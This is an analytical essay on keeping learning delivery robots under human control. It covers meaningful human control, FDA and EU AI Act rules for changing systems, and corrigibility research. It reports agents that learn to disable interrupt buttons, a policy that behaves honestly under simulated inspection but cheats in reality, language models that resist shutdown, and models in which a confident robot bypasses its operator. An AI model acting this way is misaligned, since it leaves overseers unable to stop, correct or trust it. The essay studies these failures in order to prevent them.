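Release approval also loses its value if the robots keep learning afterwards. Suppose each nightly update can change the probability of any action in any situation by at most ε. After *n* nights, that probability may have changed by as much as *n*ε. With ε = 0.01, a policy that stopped on a wet ramp with probability 0.6 when the reviewer approved it might stop with probability 0.3 after 30 nights, even though no single update would look alarming.

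Measuring every change from the approved version prevents this drift. If no probability may move more than 0.05 from its approved value, the robot still stops on the ramp with probability at least 0.55, however long it learns. Enforcing such a limit in every situation is difficult for a large neural network, which makes methods that prove properties of a whole region of policies, such as *SafeAdapt*, attractive. Staged updating is simpler. It keeps the policy fixed between releases, so the reviewer's decision applies to the policy the robot is using on the street.

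### Tracking and tracing

The usual standard for how much intervention amounts to control is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments adopted it before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave a philosophical account of it with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

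Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger yet be unable to do it, so the mechanism does not respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons and is those people's own.

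The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Even if its results have been good so far, the system must be one that would have behaved differently if the facts or reasons had been different, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. One example of a program that fails this condition learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have answered "wolf" for a husky in snow, so it was tracking the background.

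Tracking need not be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for probabilistic systems and accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for a particular purpose. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* also treats tracking as a matter of degree. The reasons a system tracks can come from people other than its operator. For example, a self-driving car should follow public authorities' traffic laws even if its passenger would prefer to ignore them.

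The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which two groups each meet only one of these requirements. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. Commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No individual meets the full condition, even though nobody intends any misuse.

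Both conditions are necessary for control, but meeting them does not make the system good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may still have meaningful control over the weapon.

### A policy that changed overnight

Monday's delivery policy fails the tracking condition in the same way as the wolf program. The robot gives way to the man outside the clinic, but it would not if he were standing on grey paving. The previous policy also failed, since the robot did not give way to him at all. Operators could see that failure, but they probably won't see the new one until the robot meets a cane user somewhere else.

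The overnight change does not by itself violate the condition. If the policy had learned to recognise canes, it would have tracked the relevant reasons better on Monday than on Friday. But each new policy has to meet the condition, even if the previous one did.

Tracing is harder to judge. The operator knows that people will blame her if the robot hits someone, but she believes it has learned about canes. The engineer who built the training process knows that it can learn the wrong cue, but assumes that operators will catch any mistakes. The same gap exists between programmers and commanders, but here it can develop in one night.

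The company might answer that its manager chose to let the robots learn and is therefore responsible for what they learn. The theory partly supports this answer. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, and a drunk driver's responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. By the same reasoning, the manager would be responsible for the consequences of Monday's policy because he or she decided to allow updates that nobody checks.

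That may be enough for blame, but for tracing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want people in the chain who can prevent bad outcomes and are motivated to do so. Unlike a person tossing a coin, who knows both possible results, a manager who permits unrestricted learning may not know what the results could be, let alone how likely they are.

The condition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" the system, so nobody has to have studied the new policy already. Whether anyone is in that position depends on time and tools. If training finishes at two in the morning and the robots leave at six, with no engineer at work in between, it is hard to argue that someone could have understood Monday's policy before the robots used it. The claim becomes plausible if the company holds the policy back until an engineer has tried it on different surfaces.

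Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users also have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks an aircraft before flying it, and that designers must make this check possible. The delivery company could, for example, tell operators at the start of each shift what has changed and which situations the engineers did not test.

It is harder to say whether a person can understand a changing system by knowing only the limits on how it can change. The definition refers to capabilities and possible effects, which suggests that knowing the limits can suffice if they are tight enough for a person to tell what might happen on the street. American and European law have both adopted versions of this idea.

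### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before manufacturers can sell them, and some later changes require a new application. This is awkward for manufacturers who expect to retrain their software regularly. A predetermined change control plan lets them describe future changes in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains.

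According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. For example, the maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might expect hospitals to buy new scanners and want to retrain the software on images from those scanners. The plan might specify which images will be used for training, how many scans from each type of scanner the new version must be tested on, and what share of strokes it must detect. It would also cover risks, such as the new version doing better on new scanners but worse on old ones. The maker would not release a version that failed the test. Extending the software to detect tumours would fall outside the plan.

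The FDA completed its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) noted in *Small Change* that the 2024 text stayed close to the earlier draft but widened its title from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August version covers all three main routes to market and explains when a modification still requires a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance does not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

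Under a change plan, the regulator decides earlier. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's rule for changing the software, and the manufacturer later applies that rule to each new version. For changes the plan covers, the FDA does not have to review the retrained software before patients encounter it. This saves time, and a reviewer may be better able to judge a clear test protocol than the changed parameters of a neural network. The arrangement works only if the protocol specifies the right tests and the manufacturer runs them honestly.

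A delivery company could write a similar plan for itself or for a city. The plan might allow retraining on new trips to improve how robots give way, require staged encounters with cane users and wheelchair users on several kinds of pavement, and limit each new version to ten robots at first. Any other change, such as a higher top speed, would need new approval.

### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that are covered by the laws in Annex I and need an outside assessment.

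Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, overseers should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Most of these requirements concern the system's actions, but they also apply indirectly to its learning, because an operator trained on one version of the policy may not understand the limits of the next. A provider that changed the policy without telling the operator would have trouble showing that she could oversee the system effectively.

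Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and includes a rule for systems that keep learning after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops. For example, delivery robots might meet delays in one district, learn to avoid it, and then collect no data showing that conditions there have improved. Residents would keep getting poor service because of the robots' earlier choices. The red-brick error arose from a coincidence in the corrections, so the feedback rule would not obviously cover it, though the general duty of robustness might.

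Article 43 deals with the release. A high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. This record resembles the American plan, but an outside authority will not always have examined it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that among the uses in Annex III, assessment by outside bodies currently concerns only biometric systems. Providers of the other systems in that annex do their own assessments, including of the changes they have planned.

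The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It did not change the text of Articles 14 and 15, and it rewrote part of Article 43, though not the paragraph on planned changes. It also postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late, so Articles 14 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I. Article 43 was not postponed and began to apply in August 2026, but it has little practical effect until the requirements assessed under it are in force.

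The rules for robots are more complicated because the European Union moved machinery into a part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on human oversight, feedback loops, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 43, so if a delivery robot counts as machinery and its AI is high-risk, its maker will have to check machinery law to find out which planned changes avoid a new assessment.

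It is also unclear under the transition rules whether retraining a system changes its design. A system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under the recitals, further units of the same model can still be sold as long as the design stays the same. Suppose a company launches a learning medical device in July 2028 and retrains it every month. If a retrained policy counts as a significant design change, the device will soon have to comply. If only new hardware or a new training method counts, the device could change greatly after launch and still remain outside the requirements.

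### What a plan can bound

A plan can limit the kind of change, the data, the training method and the number of robots that receive a new version at first. It can also set a pass mark and require the company to keep the old policy ready in case the new one fails. The company controls all of these, so an auditor can check whether it followed the plan.

The effects of the change are harder to limit. A plan for the clinic case would catch the mistake only if its author had thought of varying the pavement. She would not need to foresee red brick, because a general requirement to test each skill in many unfamiliar places would probably be enough. But every plan omits some conditions its author did not think of. People on the street also change their behavior in response to the robots. If they start stepping in front of a robot that always gives way, tests from before the release will be of little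 use in predicting how it copes.

The pass mark has to be based on a fixed standard. Suppose a plan lets each version be up to half a percentage point worse at giving way than the one before, in exchange for faster deliveries. After 20 releases, the robots could be ten points worse even though every release met the plan. Comparing each version with the originally approved policy would prevent this, but the company would need new approval if new conditions made the original standard unsuitable.

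A more basic difficulty is deciding how broad the plan should be. If it allows "improvements to navigation", it covers almost anything, and the regulator who approves it learns very little about what the robot will become. Allowing retraining only on wet ramps is informative, but the company will need further approval every time it meets a new problem. Regulators can reasonably accept a broader plan where mistakes are small and the company can undo them quickly. They should require a narrow plan, or examine the changed policy itself before release, when a change could kill someone the first time it goes wrong.

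## Whether a learning system will accept correction

Stop buttons, corrections and change plans all fail if the robot learns to get around them. They rely on corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues defined in 2015. Under their definition, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have a default incentive to resist. A robot can have this incentive without a survival instinct. For example, a delivery robot cannot deliver a meal after someone switches it off, so training that rewards only deliveries may favour behaviour that keeps it running.

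Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, lists four requirements from Soares's work:

- The system has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself.
- It has an incentive to create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops one requirement from the list, that a system should not cause shutdown requests, because it may be right for a system to encourage people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe. For example, a delivery robot with failing brakes should ask to be stopped. Some frontier language models resist shutdown when they have tasks left to finish, according to a 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish that *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites.

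### How an interruption becomes a lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of going outside and carrying boxes in. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring travel time, going outside yields 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

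The designer gave the robot the right rewards, and the person was right to rescue it from the rain. The bias arises because the robot's training treats the rescue as part of the task. Delivery robots could similarly learn to avoid a busy crossing if operators often stopped them there.

A robot may also learn to prevent the interruption. In a simulation in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent earned reward by standing on a blue cell, and a person could interrupt it with a button. When the person used the button during training, the agent learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to the blue cell. Even with this detour, it earned 9,945 points, 22 below the maximum. The proposed remedy moves the agent into a virtual world during an interruption, where it continues to collect reward as if nothing had happened. This removes the reason to disable the button, but it requires a simulation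 that the agent cannot tell from the real world.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state *s*, the robot chooses action *a* with probability

θ·*I*(*s*)·π_INT(*a*|*s*) + (1 − θ·*I*(*s*))·π(*a*|*s*)

Here π is the robot's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy, such as "stop". *I*(*s*) is 1 if somebody has called for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the robot then obeys. During an interruption, the robot records that it chose to stop, rather than that it tried to carry a box and failed.

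A learner is safely interruptible if, despite any interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a learner has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s*′, it updates the table as follows:

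*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)·*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α·[*r* + γ·max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum is over every action *a*′ available in *s*′, so Q-learning updates as if the robot will take the best one next. Sarsa, another standard method, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the robot actually takes next.

Suppose the warehouse robot does one job a day, with no discounting. Once it is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning uses the larger value, so it values going outside at 1, more than the 0.6 for staying inside, however often it rains. Sarsa averages over what the robot does, including the stops, and values going outside at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their simple repair, Safe-Sarsa, updates the table using an action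 drawn from the robot's own policy, even if an interruption forced the robot to do something else.

The proof covers only what happens in the limit. It assumes a finite number of states and requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. If the robot obeyed every interruption, it might never try some actions, so θ, the probability that it obeys, has to start below 1 and rise towards it. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stop commands. An operator who kept pressing would soon succeed, but at a kerb even one ignored command could be fatal. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) points out that such slow schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt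 at every step, and that faster ones may work in practice.

### The cost of ignoring interruptions

Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to interruptions because they approach different objectives in the long run. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa is "on-policy", but Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction does not explain the difference. A version of Sarsa much like Orseau and Armstrong's repair is still on-policy, yet it ignores interruptions.

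Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on a small grid where a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and a repaired version of Sarsa mostly left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest reward, learned to disable it. On another grid, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky that made its later moves erratic. The two algorithms that had mostly left the switch alone drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa learn without accounting for changes to their actions, whether a supervisor or the whisky causes them. Designers can avoid the whisky problem by recording the damage as a change in the world, but they have to decide in advance which events to treat that way.

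In a further experiment, the agent could do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in its rewards for an extra point. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the policy cheated there. Q-learning cheated in both settings, so the supervisor kept catching it. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced a policy that was honest in simulation and cheated in reality. This policy earned more reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable because its cheating shows the supervisor that the rewards are wrong.

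Safe interruptibility has another drawback when people want to teach a robot, because it removes stops from what the robot learns about its task. That is right for a warehouse robot stopped because of rain, but an operator who stops a delivery robot in front of someone with a white cane wants it to learn from the stop. If the robot did learn from stops, operators would again need a separate "this time only" control for those it should not learn from.

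### Several learners

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that robots that are safely interruptible individually may not be safely interruptible as a group. In their example, two self-driving cars learn on a narrow road. Each earns reward for going fast and loses a little for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, since the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose by slowing down. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he is afraid to brake, although his controls still work.

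Because the best policy for each learner depends on what the others do, El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition with dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that the learners keep exploring every state and action, and that interruptions do not affect how they update their estimates for a given state and action. Q-learning satisfies this definition if every learner sees what all the others did, but it can fail even in a very simple game if each learner sees only its own actions. Suppose two learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match, while interruptions force the first to play 0 and the second to play 1. As interruptions become more frequent, playing 0 almost never earns the first learner a point, so it learns that 0 is a bad choice because it cannot tell that the interruptions caused the mismatches.

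The remedy is to signal every learner whenever someone interrupts any of them, and to discard those steps from training. For a large fleet, this could waste much of the data. If each of a thousand robots has a 0.1% chance of interruption at each step, about 63% of steps include at least one interruption. A company could discard only the steps in which someone interrupted a nearby robot, but it would then have to show that distant robots do not affect one another.

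Discarding data from interrupted steps is also safe only if the chance of an interruption does not depend on the action's outcome. This condition holds in El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, but often not when human operators decide when to interrupt. If they stop a robot only after it starts to slide, discarding those steps removes the failures from the data, just as discarding trips that ended in a takeover does.

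### The off-switch game

A robot could instead treat a stop as evidence that its action was a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

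If the robot acts, the expected value is E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the robot considers possible. If it defers to a perfect judge, the person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Because max(*U*, 0) is always at least *U* and at least 0, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

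Suppose a delivery robot considers a shortcut across a square, with utility *U* of +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring to a perfect judge has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the judge prevents the loss. Deferring therefore serves the robot's own goal, so it doesn't need a separate rule telling it to obey.

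People also make mistakes. If the person wrongly stops a good action with probability *e* and wrongly allows a bad one with the same probability, deferring yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is greater than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so a robot this uncertain should defer even to somebody who is wrong almost half the time.

### What learning does to the reason to defer

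Now suppose that after thousands of crossings, the robot's estimated probability that the shortcut is good has risen from 0.7 to 0.99. Acting yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so deferring is better only when *e* is below about 0.02. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring wins while the error rate is below |
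|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

As a robot learns and becomes more confident, it has less reason to defer to its operator. It may defer to her in its first month but bypass her in its second year, even though she is no worse at her job and nobody has changed its goal.

The result also holds when the two error rates differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, a person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person wrongly stops the good shortcut about 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one about 2% of the time. Deferring then yields about 6.1 when the robot's confidence is 0.7, far more than acting does. At 0.99, deferring yields about 8.7, less than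 the 9.7 from acting.

For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general advantage of deferring:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(*C*)

The term E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decisions respond to the true value of the action, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and so does the benefit of asking, but the loss from an unnecessary override remains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that if the person is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

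Deferring less is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Unjustified confidence, however, can make a robot defer too little. Suppose the shortcut is good only 70% of the time but the robot's estimate is 0.99, perhaps because it practised only on dry days. If the operator errs 5% of the time, the robot still acts without deferring and gains 1 on average. Deferring would have gained 6.35, so the robot ignores the operator when her judgement is most useful.

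Designers could limit the robot's confidence. With these payoffs, a robot whose estimate never exceeded 0.97 would always defer to an operator who errs 5% of the time. But it would also ask about shortcuts that are 99.9% safe, and lose value each time the operator wrongly refused. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from exaggerated uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. For an adaptive robot, the right level of uncertainty changes over time, and should rise again when snow falls or the company fits new wheels.

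### When the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch result depends on the robot giving the truth some probability. Carey gives an example where it doesn't. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as either 2 or +54. Both are better than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person says. The true value is −50 in half of these cases, or 5% of all cases. This produces an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2.

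Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the robot uses the same faulty reward to decide whether to obey. If its designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the order, which yields 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the states where the command works if it can reach its goal without them.

Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts itself down to collect it. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have earned, the robot has no reason to resist the command once it can receive it. But it will still avoid receiving the command if that brings even a small gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

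One reply is to widen the robot's uncertainty to cover programming errors. Carey answers that reasoning over all possible worlds and sets of values is computationally intractable, and that any shortcut could contain its own errors. Another proposal is for the robot to follow orders for a trial period, then defer permanently if its model predicts those orders badly. Carey objects that a robot that cannot distinguish two actions could pass this test. For example, a delivery robot that represented "slow down" and "stop" as the same action would predict its operator's orders perfectly, then slow down when she told it to stop.

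The one-in-ten error rate is invented, and Carey's examples do not measure how often such faults occur. But they show that uncertainty about goals should not be the only reason a robot obeys. People most need a stop button when something else in the system has failed, and that may be the part meant to make the robot uncertain.

### When the robot knows something the person does not

Even a robot with a perfect model may have a reason not to defer. In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely,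 and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. The best arrangement therefore has the assistant bypass the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

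Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user knows only the first digit of the version number. When she knows the full number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to ask about only one type of code. She can then infer the type from the request and use the version number to refuse only the worst combination of the two.

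Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the user everything it knows, always deferring is again among the best arrangements. But if it can share only part of what it knows, being able to share slightly more can make it defer less. Partial communication is the realistic case, since a delivery robot cannot send an operator everything its sensors have recorded in a form she can absorb in two seconds.

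Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing people can be a concern even when it gives them the highest payoff in the model, because that payoff may leave out some of what they want. The model also assumes a single decision and no penalty for taking up the person's attention, and Garber and colleagues do not know how often their stranger examples would arise in practice.

The robot may also be able to learn what the person wants without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such a source as a basic condition of the result, alongside the accuracy of the robot's uncertainty. A delivery robot that could predict complaints from customers' past ratings would gain less from an operator's opinion.

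### Keeping the stop separate

Some researchers therefore make deference a goal in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities and proves that they guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this framework as lexicographic, meaning that higher-ranked utilities always take priority over lower-ranked ones, and notes that the agent does not need to be uncertain about people's preferences. An agent that became more confident in the value of a shortcut would then have no less reason to obey. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead converts an existing goal into one that lets the agent accept updates. Both approaches answer the objection about private information better than they answer Carey's objection, because a programmer could also make a mistake in the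 utility for obedience, and training could fail to instil it.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that checks for shutdown commands and can override everything else. It should work even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and preferably a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not build one.

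On a delivery robot, the module could be a radio-controlled switch that cuts power to the motors and that no software update can alter. The policy would still choose the route, so it might learn that the robot is stopped less often on streets with poor reception. The company could remove this advantage by making the switch cut the power whenever the signal is lost. The robot would then complete fewer deliveries on those streets, and training would favour streets where the operator's signal can reach it.

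## How moderated autonomy decides when a machine acts and when it asks

A stop button only works once an action has begun, so people also have to decide beforehand which actions a robot may start without asking. Under moderated autonomy, they decide this task by task, allowing the robot to do more when evidence supports it and less after a failure. For example, a delivery robot might drive alone on dry pavement, ask at every road crossing, and lose its permission to climb kerbs after tipping over on one.

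### Related ideas

Roboticists have several names for autonomy that changes while a machine works. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, reviewed 42 papers on the subject. The 30 that gave a definition used six terms: adjustable, adaptive, variable, sliding, adaptable and dynamic autonomy. Some authors call autonomy adjustable when a person changes it and adaptive when the robot does, but others use the words interchangeably. Reinmund and colleagues prefer "variable autonomy" for a robot whose level of autonomy varies during operation in response to changes in context.

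One example is a rescue robot that an operator drives while the radio link is good and that drives itself when the link fails. It gains this independence because the operator can't reach it, whether or not it drives well. Under moderated autonomy, it would enter a dead zone alone only if it had already performed well enough in similar places to be given permission.

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report distinguished shared control, where the person and the computer are active at the same time, from traded control, where they take turns. An operator shares control when she steers while the robot brakes for obstacles, and trades control when she drives the robot out of a hole and then returns control to it. Both terms describe who is doing the work at a given moment, whether or not the robot has shown it can do its part.

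*Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024), a chapter on military systems, builds on the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason well only within a simplified model of the world because their memory and attention are limited. Schraagen argues that machines, too, are autonomous only within a simplified model, and that people set the bounds. Before a weapon selects anything, hundreds of people may have decided on its task, conditions and constraints. He doubts that commanders would accept a weapon that changes its own rules without human intervention, because they could not predict what it would do. He explains why every machine's autonomy has limits, but says less about how a limit should move when the machine keeps learning, which is the problem moderated autonomy addresses.

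Other researchers rank systems on a scale of levels. A single level doesn't show which parts of the work are automated, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. At a crossing, a delivery robot might film the traffic, estimate each car's speed and drive across by itself, while a person decides when to go.

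Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels for software agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

1. As an operator, the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over its part.
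3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user only removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

Because the agent's abilities are the same throughout, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. This matters for control because a company can improve a robot without giving it more freedom.

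Reinmund and colleagues report a common complaint that scales of autonomy levels treat human control and machine autonomy as a trade-off. But a delivery robot can drive itself all day within a map, speed limit and opening hours that its operator chose, so both the robot and the operator have a good deal of control. Scales also don't specify when a machine should move from one level to the next. Someone has to decide that by comparing the risk of letting the machine act with the drawbacks of making it ask.

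### A rule for acting or asking

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a crossing. Let *p* be the probability that it crosses successfully alone, *L* the loss if it fails, and *c* the cost of getting help, including the operator's time and the delay. If it goes alone, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If help always works, asking costs *c* and nothing else. The robot should therefore act alone when

(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

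With *L* = 100 and *c* = 2, the robot should act alone only if *p* exceeds 0.98. A robot that succeeds 97% of the time would lose 3 on average by acting alone and 2 by asking, so it should ask every time.

If an operator's help fails with probability *e*, the expected loss from asking is *c* + *eL*, and the robot should act alone when *p* > 1 − *e* − *c*/*L*. An operator who fails once in a hundred crossings lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.97. An unreliable operator is therefore a reason to let the robot do more by itself, though training or replacing the operator may be better.

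The choice of *L* matters more than the algebra. The company saves *c* when the robot doesn't ask, but a pedestrian bears most of the harm if the robot fails. A company that counted only its own expected compensation payments might set *L* at 20, which would lower the threshold to 0.9 and permit a failure rate five times as high. The rule doesn't specify whose losses to include, so those who bear *c* should not set *L* alone.

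The company can't observe *p* directly, so it has to infer it from trials. If *p* were 0.98 or lower, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be at most 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 149. A run of 149 independent crossings without a failure therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that *p* exceeds 0.98. The number of trials needed rises almost in proportion to the stakes, as the table shows for *c* = 2.

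| Loss from failure | Success rate the robot must exceed | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 1,497 |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 | 14,978 |

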